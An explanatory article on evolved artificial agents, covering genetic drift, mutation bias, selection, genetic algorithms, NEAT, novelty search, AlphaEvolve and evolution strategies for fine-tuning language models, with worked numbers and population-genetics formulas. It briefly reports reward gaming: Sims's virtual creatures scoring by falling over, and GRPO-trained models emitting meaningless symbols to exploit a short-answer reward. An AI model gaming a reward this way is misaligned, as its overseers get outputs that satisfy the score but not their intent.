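# Evolved artificial agents: how mutation, selection and drift change their behaviour

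## What are evolved agents, and what does drift mean?

An evolved agent is a program or robot produced by an evolutionary algorithm, in which a computer copies earlier versions with small random changes, tests the copies, keeps those that do well and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Researchers have used this method since at least the 1990s to design robot controllers, virtual animals, game players, lenses and repairs to faulty software, and more recently to rewrite the instructions that steer chatbots. The results often behave in ways that the designers did not request or expect, and people tend to attribute this to "drift". That word covers processes with different causes, so a fix for one may have no effect on another.

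### A six-legged robot

*Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) describes one of the simplest cases in the field, a simulated six-legged robot that has 400 time-steps to move the centre of its body as far forward as possible. Its score is the distance divided by 12.5, which is the longest distance from some preliminary trials, rounded. A score of 1 therefore means the robot went roughly as far as the best robot in those trials. The score does not depend on how the robot moves, so trotting, hopping and dragging three unused legs all score the same if they take the robot equally far forward.

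A neural network drives the legs. This is a program made of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. A language model is a very large neural network trained to continue text. A system prompt is a standing instruction, in ordinary words, that the model receives before a user's request.

Each agent has a genome, the inherited description from which the computer builds it. *Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (2007) bred controllers for a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot, and used the list of the network's weights as the genome, each weight normally between −1 and 1. A list of weights would also work for the six-legged robot. A genome can also be a piece of prose. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, evolved system prompts that descended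 from one beginning "You are an AI assistant for an arithmetic-answering service." Every agent ran on the same language model, so the agents differed only in their prompts, and a new agent inherited only the prompt from its parent.

The phenotype consists of the traits and behaviour of the agent built from a genome. For the robot, that means its gait: which legs move when, how hard they push, and whether the body stays upright. The algorithm changes the genome but measures the phenotype, and the relationship between the two can be complicated. Changing one weight may leave the gait exactly as it was, or it may make the robot fall over.

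The fitness function is the automatic score that determines which agents the algorithm copies. The designer's wishes affect the process only through this function, and only as far as its formula expresses them. The population is the set of agents in existence at one time, and a generation is one round of copying and testing. In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, each of 30 parents produced five offspring, the best 30 of those 150 became the next parents, and the run lasted 250 generations. The run produced 37,500 controllers and took between one and three hours on the computers of the day. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe much the same scheme in current work on neural networks, where the algorithm scores a population and adds random noise to the weights of the best performers.

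Adding noise is one example of a mutation operator, the procedure that changes a genome during copying. Pilgrim and colleagues used text prompts as genomes, so they had no numbers to add noise to. Instead, they told a language model to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation".

### What evolution needs

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents (heredity), and the differences must affect how many copies each member leaves (differential copying). None of these conditions requires DNA or anything alive, a point that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

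The robots meet all three conditions. Their weights differ, an offspring's weights are its parent's plus a little noise, and robots that go further leave more offspring. If the algorithm picked parents at random, the robots would still vary and inherit their parents' weights, and the population would still change from one generation to the next, but it would no longer change consistently towards robots that go further. Much of the confusion about drift comes from forgetting that a population can change a good deal without selection.

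Differential copying can happen in two ways. The robot's designer works like a horse breeder, deciding in advance what counts as good and copying accordingly. In an open-ended system, nobody sets a target. The standard example is Avida, a software world in which small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes selection in Avida as implicit, because a program's fitness is just its chance of leaving offspring, which is better if it copies itself faster. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this distinction to modern AI as "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios.

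The line between breeding agents towards a goal and letting them evolve without one is not sharp. Pilgrim and colleagues select agents through a market, where mutated copies of profitable agents replace those that go bankrupt, but they concede that this design amounts to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function. The distinction still matters for the word "unintended", because a breeder can compare the outcome with a stated goal, while in Avida it can only be compared with the starting point.

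### Chance, a leaning operator, and the wrong score

Behavioural drift, in the broad sense, is any gradual change in a system's behaviour from its starting point, whatever the cause. Any of three causes could change the six-legged robot's gait.

Genetic drift is change in a population's make-up caused by chance in which agents the algorithm copies. Suppose that the robot's body is symmetrical, and that half of the 30 parents lead with their left legs and half with their right. Both gaits cover the same distance. A mutation that turns one into the other is a neutral mutation, a change to the genome that does not alter fitness, even though it visibly changes the walk. Each generation, the algorithm selects 30 parents from 150 offspring, and chance decides among those with equal scores. The number of left-leaders rises and falls until eventually one type holds all 30 places. This is fixation,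 the point at which every member of a population carries the same variant. Drift works faster in small populations than in large ones. It can also happen without tied scores. Avida has no score, but some programs are removed from its fixed-size grid at random, and *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) counts this removal as a form of genetic drift.

Mutation bias is a tendency of the mutation operator to produce some kinds of change more often than others. Bullock, in *Are Artificial Mutation Biases Unnatural?*, found it in ordinary code. Suppose the robot's weights must stay between −1 and 1. If a random nudge takes a weight from 0.95 to 1.1, the obvious fix is for the program to set it back to 1. But a weight at 1 then tends to stay there, because half of all further nudges point outward and are also set back to 1. In Bullock's simulations, traits under this rule piled up at their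 limits without any selection. A robot with most of its weights at the limits would probably snap its legs from one end position to the other instead of swinging them smoothly as its ancestors did, even though its fitness score never rewarded snapping.

Mutation is biased in biology too. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter DNA mutations are transitions, which are swaps between chemically similar letters, while an unbiased process would give about 33% (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025, *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*).

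Selection itself can favour behaviour the designer did not want. The designer wanted a robot that walks, but the formula measures where the centre of the body ends up. A controller that walks for 390 steps and then throws the robot flat on its face might gain half a body length, and the algorithm would copy it in preference to one that kept the robot on its feet. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case from 1994, when Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them on average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, some with an added somersault. Sims had to change the simulation so that a creature's initial stance settled before scoring began. A larger population or a fairer mutation operator would not have helped, because falling over earned a better score than crawling.

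Selection can also change a trait that the score ignores. If the weights that make the robot fast also make it pound its feet, selecting for distance will make pounding more common too. Biologists call this a correlated response, meaning a change in one trait caused by selection on another trait tied to it. It counts as an effect of selection because the pounding would not have spread without the pressure for distance.

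*Constructive neutral evolution*, a paper on evolutionary theory, divides evolution into two processes, the introduction of variants and the sorting of them. Mutation bias means that some variants are introduced more often than others. Selection is sorting that favours some variants, and genetic drift is sorting that favours none. The paper adds that a bias in introduction can affect the outcome even when selection spreads the variant through the population. Suppose two new gaits would each improve the robot's distance by the same amount, but the mutation operator produces one of them ten times as often. The more common gait will usually arise first and take over. It spreads by selection because it improves distance, but mutation bias is the reason the population usually ends up with that gait rather than the other.

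The phrase "mutation-driven drift" properly covers only mutation bias and genetic drift among mutations, which both change behaviour without selection by the score. It doesn't cover the falling creatures, although people often apply it to them because mutations produced them. Mutations produce the raw material of every evolved behaviour, including the wanted ones, so by that reasoning a robot that learned to walk properly would also be a case of drift. Even specialists use "drift" loosely. Bullock writes that his clipping rule might favour extreme values "merely through evolutionary drift", although he has identified a mutation bias.

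### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can rarely tell from the finished gait which cause produced it, so they need comparisons. The easiest is to run an early robot and a late one through the same 400 steps. If the late robot goes further but loses that advantage when the experimenter edits out its final lunge, selection accounts for the lunge. If left-leading and right-leading robots score the same, selection for distance doesn't explain why one replaced the other.

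Repeating the whole run from the same starting population gives more evidence about the cause. Under genetic drift alone, about half of the repeats should end with left-leaders and half with right-leaders. A mutation bias would push every repeat in the same direction, for instance towards snapping legs. *Towards evolutionary predictions* reviews theory that mutation bias is the only thing that makes separate populations evolve in parallel when selection is absent. Selection also produces parallel change, so ten runs that all end in a lunge rule out chance as the main cause but don't distinguish selection from mutation bias.

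Varying the population size is another way to test the role of chance. With 3,000 parents instead of 30, the luck of individual copying events largely averages out, so a change that depends on genetic drift should slow down a great deal, while one that depends on the operator or the score should persist. Digital organisms suit this kind of test because the experimenter can set the population size, and *Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) used Avida to examine population size and genetic drift in this way.

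To separate the effects of selection and mutation bias, an experimenter has to remove one of them. A neutral control removes selection by picking parents at random, while copying, mutation and everything else stay as they were in the real experiment. Pilgrim and colleagues included one in their study. Each round, they removed two of the 20 agents at random and replaced them with mutated copies of randomly chosen parents. They chose two so that turnover would match or exceed the average in their market runs, because less copying would also have meant less mutation. In an earlier, 2024 study of cooperation among language-model agents over ten generations, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule out mutation bias as the source of the changes they saw.

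A single neutral run mixes chance and bias, so separating them takes many runs. The average movement across those runs estimates the bias, and the scatter around that average shows the effect of chance. The distance between the neutral runs and the selected runs shows what selection contributed. Even with ten neutral runs, Pilgrim and colleagues could not rule out some bias in their operator.

Researchers can also leave selection on and examine the mutation operator directly. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) used this approach in Avida, whose genomes consist of 28 kinds of instruction. The study plotted how often mutation supplied each instruction against how common that instruction was in the evolved populations, and repeated this under four mutation settings with 25 populations each. An instruction that was more common than its supply rate had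 been preferentially kept. The pattern of abundances stayed largely the same even when the supply changed considerably, which suggests that it came mainly from selection rather than mutation bias. The equivalent test for the robot would replace the clipping rule with one that bounces illegal weights back into the legal range. Bullock found no overall pull towards the limits under that rule, so if the legs still snapped, clipping was not the cause.

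Neutral controls have a weakness when the agent starts out competent. In the robot experiment, selection spreads better gaits and removes controllers that no longer work. The lottery stops both. Most random changes to a working controller do harm, so after enough generations a neutral population of robots will probably be unable to walk. Comparing it with the selected population would confirm that selection matters, but would do little to explain why the selected robots lead with the left. The control is informative for a particular trait if that trait is measured while the robots can still walk.

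## How does an evolutionary algorithm build an agent?

The genetic algorithm is the most familiar kind of evolutionary algorithm, and one generation of it is small enough to work through by hand.

### One generation with numbers

Suppose the six-legged robot ran on a network with only three weights. The computer fills four genomes with random numbers, builds a controller from each, and has the robot walk for 400 steps with each controller. The score is again the distance the robot walks divided by 12.5.

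| Controller | Weights | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, −0.50, 0.90 | 5 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.70, 0.10, −0.30 | 9 | 0.72 |
| C | −0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 2 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.10, 0.80, −0.20 | 7 | 0.56 |

The next generation also has four places. The algorithm copies B, the best controller, unchanged into one of them. This is called elitism, and it prevents a harmful mutation from destroying the best genome found so far.

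Tournament selection supplies the parents for the other three places. The algorithm draws two controllers at random, and the one with the higher score becomes a parent. Of the six possible pairs, B wins three, D wins two, A wins one and C wins none, so B becomes the parent half the time, D a third of the time and A a sixth of the time. A larger tournament makes selection harsher. If all four controllers entered every tournament, B would be the only parent.

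Say the first two tournaments pick D and B. Crossover combines their genomes, here by tossing a coin to decide which parent supplies each weight. The child gets its first and third weights from B and its second from D, which gives 0.70, 0.80, −0.30. Gaussian mutation then adds to each weight a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, about two-thirds of these numbers fall between −0.1 and 0.1, and very few fall outside −0.3 to 0.3. Adding 0.04, −0.13 and 0.07 changes the child's weights to 0.74, 0.67, −0.23.

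The next child has A and B as parents and happens to get only its first weight from A. For the last child, D wins both tournaments, so crossover has no effect and only mutation makes the child different from D. The computer then tests the new generation.

| Controller | Weights | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, unchanged | 0.70, 0.10, −0.30 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Child of B and D | 0.74, 0.67, −0.23 | 11 | 0.88 |
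| Child of A and B | 0.11, 0.12, −0.45 | 3 | 0.24 |
| Child of D alone | 0.21, 0.75, −0.17 | 7.5 | 0.60 |

The average score has risen from 0.46 to 0.61, and the child of B and D will be the next elite. But all four agents now have a negative third weight. A won a tournament, but its value of 0.90 was lost because a coin toss gave its child B's third weight instead. The algorithm never tested 0.90 with B's other two weights, so it may have been a good value. Chance removes variants like this even when selection is working properly, and it does so very often in a population of four.

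Real genetic algorithms vary each of these steps. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) used about a thousand networks, each with more than four million weights, to play Atari video games from the screen pixels. They left out crossover and replaced tournaments with truncation selection, in which only the top scorers can be parents, each with an equal chance. The games included some randomness, so the top scorer in a generation might just have been lucky. They therefore tested each of the ten best networks 30 more times before choosing the elite.

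Such and colleagues compared this algorithm with three established methods on 13 games. It had the best score on three of them, about as many as each of the other methods, although they call the comparison preliminary because they had few runs per game. On two games, Skiing and Venture, it beat the final score of DQN, a standard method of reinforcement learning (training that adjusts an agent towards whatever earned it more reward), within one generation. That leaves little time for evolution, and random search alone also beat DQN on three of the 13 games, so some of the algorithm's success may come from testing many random networks rather than from evolution.

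### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy keeps one central genome instead of a population of rivals. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that is now the usual starting point. In each round, the computer makes n copies of the central list of weights, θ, adds different random noise to each copy and tests them all. It then throws the copies away and moves the centre:

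θ_new = θ + (α / (nσ)) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here εᵢ is the list of random numbers drawn for copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, Fᵢ is that copy's score, and the learning rate α sets how far the centre moves. The higher a copy's score, the more the centre moves in the direction of that copy's noise.

For example, a single weight of 0.5, with σ at 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, gives two copies with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If they score 0.60 and 0.50 respectively, the sum is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, and dividing by nσ, which is 0.2, gives 0.5. This is the slope of the score between the two copies, since the score rises by 0.10 as the weight rises by 0.2. With α at 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to 0.55.

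With many weights, the slope becomes a gradient, g, which lists the slope for each weight and points in the direction where the score rises fastest. If the noise is small, a copy's score is roughly F(θ) + σ(g·ε), which is the centre's score plus the sum of each weight's slope multiplied by the change in that weight. The formula multiplies this score by ε and averages over many copies. The F(θ) part averages to zero because the noise is negative as often as it is positive. In the other part, the square of each random number averages to 1 and the product of two different ones averages to 0. This leaves σg, which the formula divides by σ to get g.

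If the noise is larger, the formula estimates the gradient of a blurred score, the average over all the noisy copies around θ. Blurring helps when the score has jumps. Small changes to one of the robot's weights may have no effect until, at some value, a foot starts to catch on the ground and the robot falls. The raw score has no useful slope there, but the average over many noisy robots falls gradually as more of them trip. Because the method follows this average, it favours regions where neighbouring genomes also score well over a single high-scoring genome surrounded by bad ones.

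For this reason, Such and colleagues class evolution strategies as a gradient method. Chance enters through the noise added to each copy, which can make the estimated direction very inaccurate when there are few copies. One variant can't replace another by chance, as left-leading robots might replace right-leading ones, because there is only one centre.

Salimans and colleagues split the testing among many parallel processes, called workers. Each worker can regenerate every other worker's noise from a known random seed, so the workers only have to exchange scores. With 1,440 workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. On Atari games, their method needed between three and ten times as much data as a standard reinforcement-learning method to reach the same final performance. Two training methods can also produce visibly different behaviour for the same score. Some of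 the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with the reinforcement-learning method they compared on that task.

### Growing a network

These methods change the weights of a network whose wiring the designer has fixed. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves the wiring too. Each entry in a NEAT genome describes one connection: which two units it joins, its weight, and whether it is switched on.

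Crossover is difficult when the parents have different wiring. If one genome lists five connections and the other eight, the third entry in one may be unrelated to the third entry in the other. NEAT solves this by numbering connections in the order they arise. Descendants inherit these numbers, called history markers, along with the connections. The algorithm then lines up the two parents' genomes by number. The child takes each shared connection from either parent at random, and takes any unshared ones from the parent with the higher score.

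New wiring usually lowers a network's score at first, because the weights around it haven't adjusted yet, and selection would quickly remove it in favour of older networks. NEAT protects it by sorting genomes into species according to how many markers they share and how similar the weights of their shared connections are. It then divides each network's score by the size of its species. A network that scores 0.6 in a species of three counts as 0.2, while one that scores 0.4 alone in its species keeps 0.4, so a network with new wiring gets some time to improve.

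NEAT starts with very small networks, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs. Mutations then add a connection or insert a new unit into an existing connection. The connection leading into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection leading out gets the old weight, so the signal passes through almost unchanged and the mutation is close to neutral. The original version has no mutations that delete units or connections, so networks would tend to grow even if the algorithm picked parents at random. This mutation bias is deliberate, and it means that a large network at the end of a run doesn't prove that the task needed one.

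### Selecting for difference

Selecting agents by score can trap the search at a poor solution. Suppose an agent in a maze scores higher the closer it gets to the exit, and a dead end stops just short of it. Agents will evolve to walk into the dead end and stay there, because any route out lowers the score at first.

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the score and copies agents that do something new. The experimenter chooses how to describe behaviour, such as by where the agent ends up, and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. In the version Such and colleagues used, an agent's novelty is its average distance from its 25 nearest neighbours in the current population and an archive of earlier agents. Each agent has a 1% chance of entering the archive. An agent that stops in the blind alley is novel the first few times, but once the archive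 holds several like it, the algorithm favours agents that stop elsewhere. Such and colleagues used novelty search to solve a deceptive maze on which their ordinary genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and two reinforcement-learning methods had all failed.

Novelty search copies agents for being different, so selection moves its populations steadily away from where they started. Someone who saw only the first and last generations might mistake this for drift. The experimenter's description of behaviour determines what counts as different. If it records only the final position, a robot that walks to a spot and one that rolls there count as the same.

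MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, still scores each agent but limits which agents compete. It divides the possible behaviours into a grid and stores the best agent found so far in each cell. For the six-legged robot, the grid might record how much of the time each foot touches the ground, in five bands per foot, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm picks a stored robot at random, mutates a copy, tests it and finds its cell. It stores the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy outscores the robot already in it.

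The result is a large collection of gaits. A gait that drags three legs can stay in the collection for the whole run because it never has to compete with one that uses all six. The designer can then pick a gait that looks sensible, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would return whichever gait scored highest.

### A language model as the mutation operator

Randomly changing a few characters in a program usually stops it from running. A language model can instead take the program as input and write a plausible variant. Given two or three earlier programs, it can also combine ideas from them, which serves as a form of crossover.

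AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and returns its scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks a parent and some other good programs from a database of earlier programs, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks a language model for an edit. It applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the result if it is worth keeping. The database borrows from MAP-Elites to hold a range of different programs instead of many copies of the current best.

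One of the programs AlphaEvolve produced searched for ways to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers, and found a procedure that needs 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve suits problems like this, where results are easy to check, because it selects programs using an evaluator's scores. A mistake in the evaluator would make it select the wrong programs, just as Karl Sims's speed score selected the wrong virtual creatures. The language models that propose the edits stay the same throughout a run, unlike agents that edit their own code.

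The same loop works on prompts, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment. Gaussian noise raises a weight as often as it lowers it, but a language model's rewrites of a program or prompt have no such symmetry. This matters for drift because the rewrites may carry a mutation bias.

### Evolving the weights of a language model

Evolution can also work on a language model's own weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, first released in September 2025, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used it to fine-tune all of a model's billions of weights, with only 30 noisy copies of the model per round. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular task. Many researchers had thought that evolving so many weights was hopeless, because earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more copies per round for networks with a few million weights.

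Their procedure is close to that of Salimans and colleagues. The noise on each weight was tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the main experiment. Each copy always chose the most likely next word, so any difference between two copies' answers came from their weights. They then standardised the scores within each round by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, so a copy that scored below average moved the centre in the opposite direction to its noise.

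The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 17 from 49, 41 and 73 with 49 − (73 − 41). Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with several forms of reinforcement learning, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO has one model answer the same question several times, then adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely. It calculates the adjustment by tracing each answer back through the network, which takes much more memory than running the model. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For reinforcement learning, it gives the best of the five results for each model.

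| Model (billions of weights) | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy came first on all seven models with the same settings for all of them, while Qiu and colleagues tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model. However, the size of the lead depends heavily on which implementation of reinforcement learning it is compared with. On the smallest Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO solved 0.5% of the puzzles and another solved 13.0%. A comparison with only the weaker one would have made the evolution strategy look almost 30 times better.

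On mathematics, the evolution strategy performed about as well as reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-weight model on competition problems and tested three saved versions. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the model scored 53.0% before training and between 76.6% and 80.6% afterwards. Three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. The evolution strategy also raised a 14-billion-weight model's score from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and a 3-billion-weight model's score from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, but Qiu and colleagues reported no reinforcement-learning scores for comparison on either task.

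Another of their experiments rewarded short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited a loophole by producing a few meaningless symbols, unless training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty. Their explanation is that the evolution strategy optimises the average reward of many slightly different models, so a loophole that works for only one exact set of weights barely raises the average. That makes sense for such loopholes, but Sims's falling creatures suggest that others survive small changes, since a tall creature still falls over if its body is slightly different. The test was also small. The original version of the study trained on two questions and evaluated on eight.

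### What later tests found

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' code and a different implementation of GRPO. Across two small models and four tasks, GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were a few percentage points. The exception was Countdown on the 1-billion-weight Llama model, where GRPO reached 37.6% and the evolution strategy 15.2%. That gap is far bigger than the three to four points that Abdi and colleagues give in their text.

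That case helps to explain why the two studies disagree. The evolution strategy scored about the same in both, 16.8% in the first and 15.2% in the second, but GRPO scored at most 14.9% in the first and 37.6% in the second. The studies measured accuracy somewhat differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but the evolution strategy's original lead on this model seems to have come more from a weak GRPO run than from its own strength. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) also report in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* that the two methods reach similar accuracy. Abdi and colleagues also found that their evolved model lost some of its earlier abilities, a finding other researchers dispute.

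Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave GRPO and an evolution strategy the same amount of computation, then measured how often a model's answer is right on a single try and how often at least one of 32 tries is right. GRPO was better on a single try and the evolution strategy was better over 32. On a set of hard mathematics tests, for example, GRPO raised single-try accuracy from 47.7% to 52.9%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 49.9%. Over 32 tries, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.9% with the evolution strategy and to 78.0% with GRPO. Training didn't always improve single-try accuracy. After training on school mathematics, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's single-try average across six tasks fell from 60.1% to 59.6%.

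GRPO tends to concentrate on answers that already work, so further tries add less. On the easier training set, it left models worse than they started over both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues argue that the varied copies in an evolution strategy help to avoid this. If one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds with one try each is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 91%. With two tries from a single model that is right half the time, the chance is only 75%. But users get the central model, not the copies, and the proof that the centre inherits this advantage depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. According to Ba and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports the same advantage over many tries, but several of that team also worked on the original study, so this isn't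 a fully independent check.

These tests support the claim that a small population can train a model with billions of weights. They don't support a general advantage for evolution over reinforcement learning, because they all used models of at most 14 billion weights, and mostly tasks with answers that a computer can check.

Ba and colleagues also tested how many copies each round needs, using three Qwen models and a set of school mathematics problems. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, 16 copies per round did almost as well as 64. They suggest that large models have more small changes that improve them, so a random sample is more likely to include some. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, needed 32 copies. With only eight, its average reward fell from 0.478 after 100 updates to 0.442 after 300. The algorithm still favoured the better copies in every round, but with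 so few of them, random noise probably outweighed the information in the scores.

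## How far can chance alone carry a population from its starting point?

Population geneticists study chance with the Wright-Fisher model, which Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher developed in the early 1930s. It has N agents, each with one genome. To fill each of the N places in the next generation, the computer picks a parent at random from the whole current generation and copies its genome, so one agent may leave three copies and another none. The model simplifies how animals breed, but Cerf (2014) points out in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection* that, with mutation and selection added, it corresponds exactly to a genetic algorithm without crossover.

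### The lottery

Without selection, the share of robots that lead with their left legs changes only by chance. If the current share is p, each place in the next generation has probability p of going to a left-leader. Crutchfield and Whalen (2010), in *Structural Drift*, compare this to tossing a biased coin N times, then using the share of heads as the coin's bias in the next round. The average change is zero. A single toss has variance p(1 − p), so the number of heads in N independent tosses has variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the number of heads by N to get the share divides the variance by N², which leaves p(1 − p)/N. With 20 robots and an even split, the standard deviation is 0.11, so the number of left-leaders typically changes by about two in one generation. With 1,000 robots, it is 0.016, or about 16 robots.

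Nothing pushes the share back after a chance change, so these changes add up until every robot leads with the same leg. Crutchfield and Whalen give a formula by Motoo Kimura and Tomoko Ohta for how long this takes. For a population of N agents with one genome each, starting from an even split, it gives about 1.4N generations, which is 28 for 20 robots and nearly 1,400 for 1,000 robots.

Diversity shrinks at a steady rate. Any two agents in the new generation have a 1/N chance of having copied the same parent, which makes them identical. Otherwise they had different parents, and they differ as often as any two agents in the previous generation did. The chance that two agents differ is therefore multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each generation, or by (1 − 1/N)^t over t generations. After 50 generations, a population of 20 agents keeps about 8% of its initial diversity, and a population of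 1,000 keeps 95%.

An evolving population can drift faster or slower than its size suggests. Suppose an algorithm tests 1,000 agents but breeds from only 20, and all the scores are equal. Two agents in the next generation then have a 1 in 20 chance of sharing a parent, so diversity disappears as fast as it would among 20 agents. Biologists say that such a population has an effective size of 20. The scheme with 30 parents and exactly five offspring each drifts slightly more slowly than its size suggests. If the 30 survivors are chosen at random from the 150 offspring, two of them share a parent with probability 4/149, which gives an effective size of about 37. Drift over 250 generations would still remove 99.9% of the initial diversity.

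Eventually every agent will descend from just one member of today's population. Without selection, all N members are equally likely to be that ancestor, so a neutral mutation that has just appeared in one agent has a 1/N chance of fixation.

Large populations still undergo neutral change in the long run. If each copy has a chance u of carrying a new neutral mutation, N agents produce Nu of them per generation and 1/N of those reach fixation, so the rate is u per generation regardless of N. A population of 3,000 fixes new neutral mutations as often as a population of 30, although each one takes far longer to spread. Comparing population sizes is therefore a good test for chance when the variants were present at the start or do some harm, but it can miss the turnover of new neutral ones.

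Chance also moves a weight that doesn't affect the score. If every copy adds zero-mean Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight's typical distance from its starting value after t generations is 0.1 × √t. That is about 1.6 after 250 generations, which is a long way for weights that started between −1 and 1. The distance doesn't depend on the population size, N.

### When chance outweighs selection

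Most mutations that matter to a designer change fitness at least a little. Kimura's formula gives the probability that one new mutation reaches fixation:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

The mutation's effect on fitness is s. For example, if s = −0.01, an agent with the mutation leaves 1% fewer copies than the others. When s is very close to zero, the numerator is roughly 2s and the denominator roughly 2Ns, so the probability is about 1/N, the same as for a neutral mutation. When s is negative, the denominator grows exponentially in magnitude with N, so the probability is close to zero in large populations.

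In a population of 20 agents, a mutation that reduces fitness by 1% (s = −0.01) spreads to every agent with probability (1 − e^0.02)/(1 − e^0.4) = −0.0202/−0.4918, or about 0.041, compared with 0.05 for a neutral mutation. With 1,000 agents, the denominator becomes 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, and the probability falls to about 4 in 100 billion.

| Agents | 1% fewer copies | Neutral | 1% more copies |
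|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000000004 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

With 20 agents, then, a slightly helpful mutation is only about one and a half times as likely to spread as a slightly harmful one. Harmful mutations usually outnumber helpful ones by a much larger ratio, so a population this small can lose fitness through many small steps even while selection is operating. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* (Joshi, Halder and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that chance dominates when s is smaller than about 1/(2N). This threshold is 2.5% for 20 agents and 0.05% for 1,000.

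The right-hand column levels off at 2%, so even a population of 1,000 loses 98% of the mutations that would improve it by 1%. A new mutation starts in a single agent, and Joshi and colleagues calculate that it has about a 37% chance of leaving no copies in the first generation. Large populations are good at keeping harmful mutations out, but chance can still eliminate a beneficial mutation in its first few generations.

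Kimura's formula assumes that the population size, N, stays constant. Joshi and colleagues found that a mutation that lets the whole population grow can spread much more often than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that nothing else changes in the mutant's descendants before the mutation spreads or dies out. For this reason, *From Bad to Good*, which applied the formula to harmful mutations in a simulated population, treats the predictions as rough.

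### Noisy scores and elites

Fitness in Kimura's formula is the relative number of copies a robot leaves, not its score on the task. When scores are exact and parents are chosen by tournament, a robot that scores 0.71 loses every tournament against one that scores 0.72. A mutation that lowers a robot's score from 0.72 to 0.71 therefore has almost no chance of spreading, even in a population of 20.

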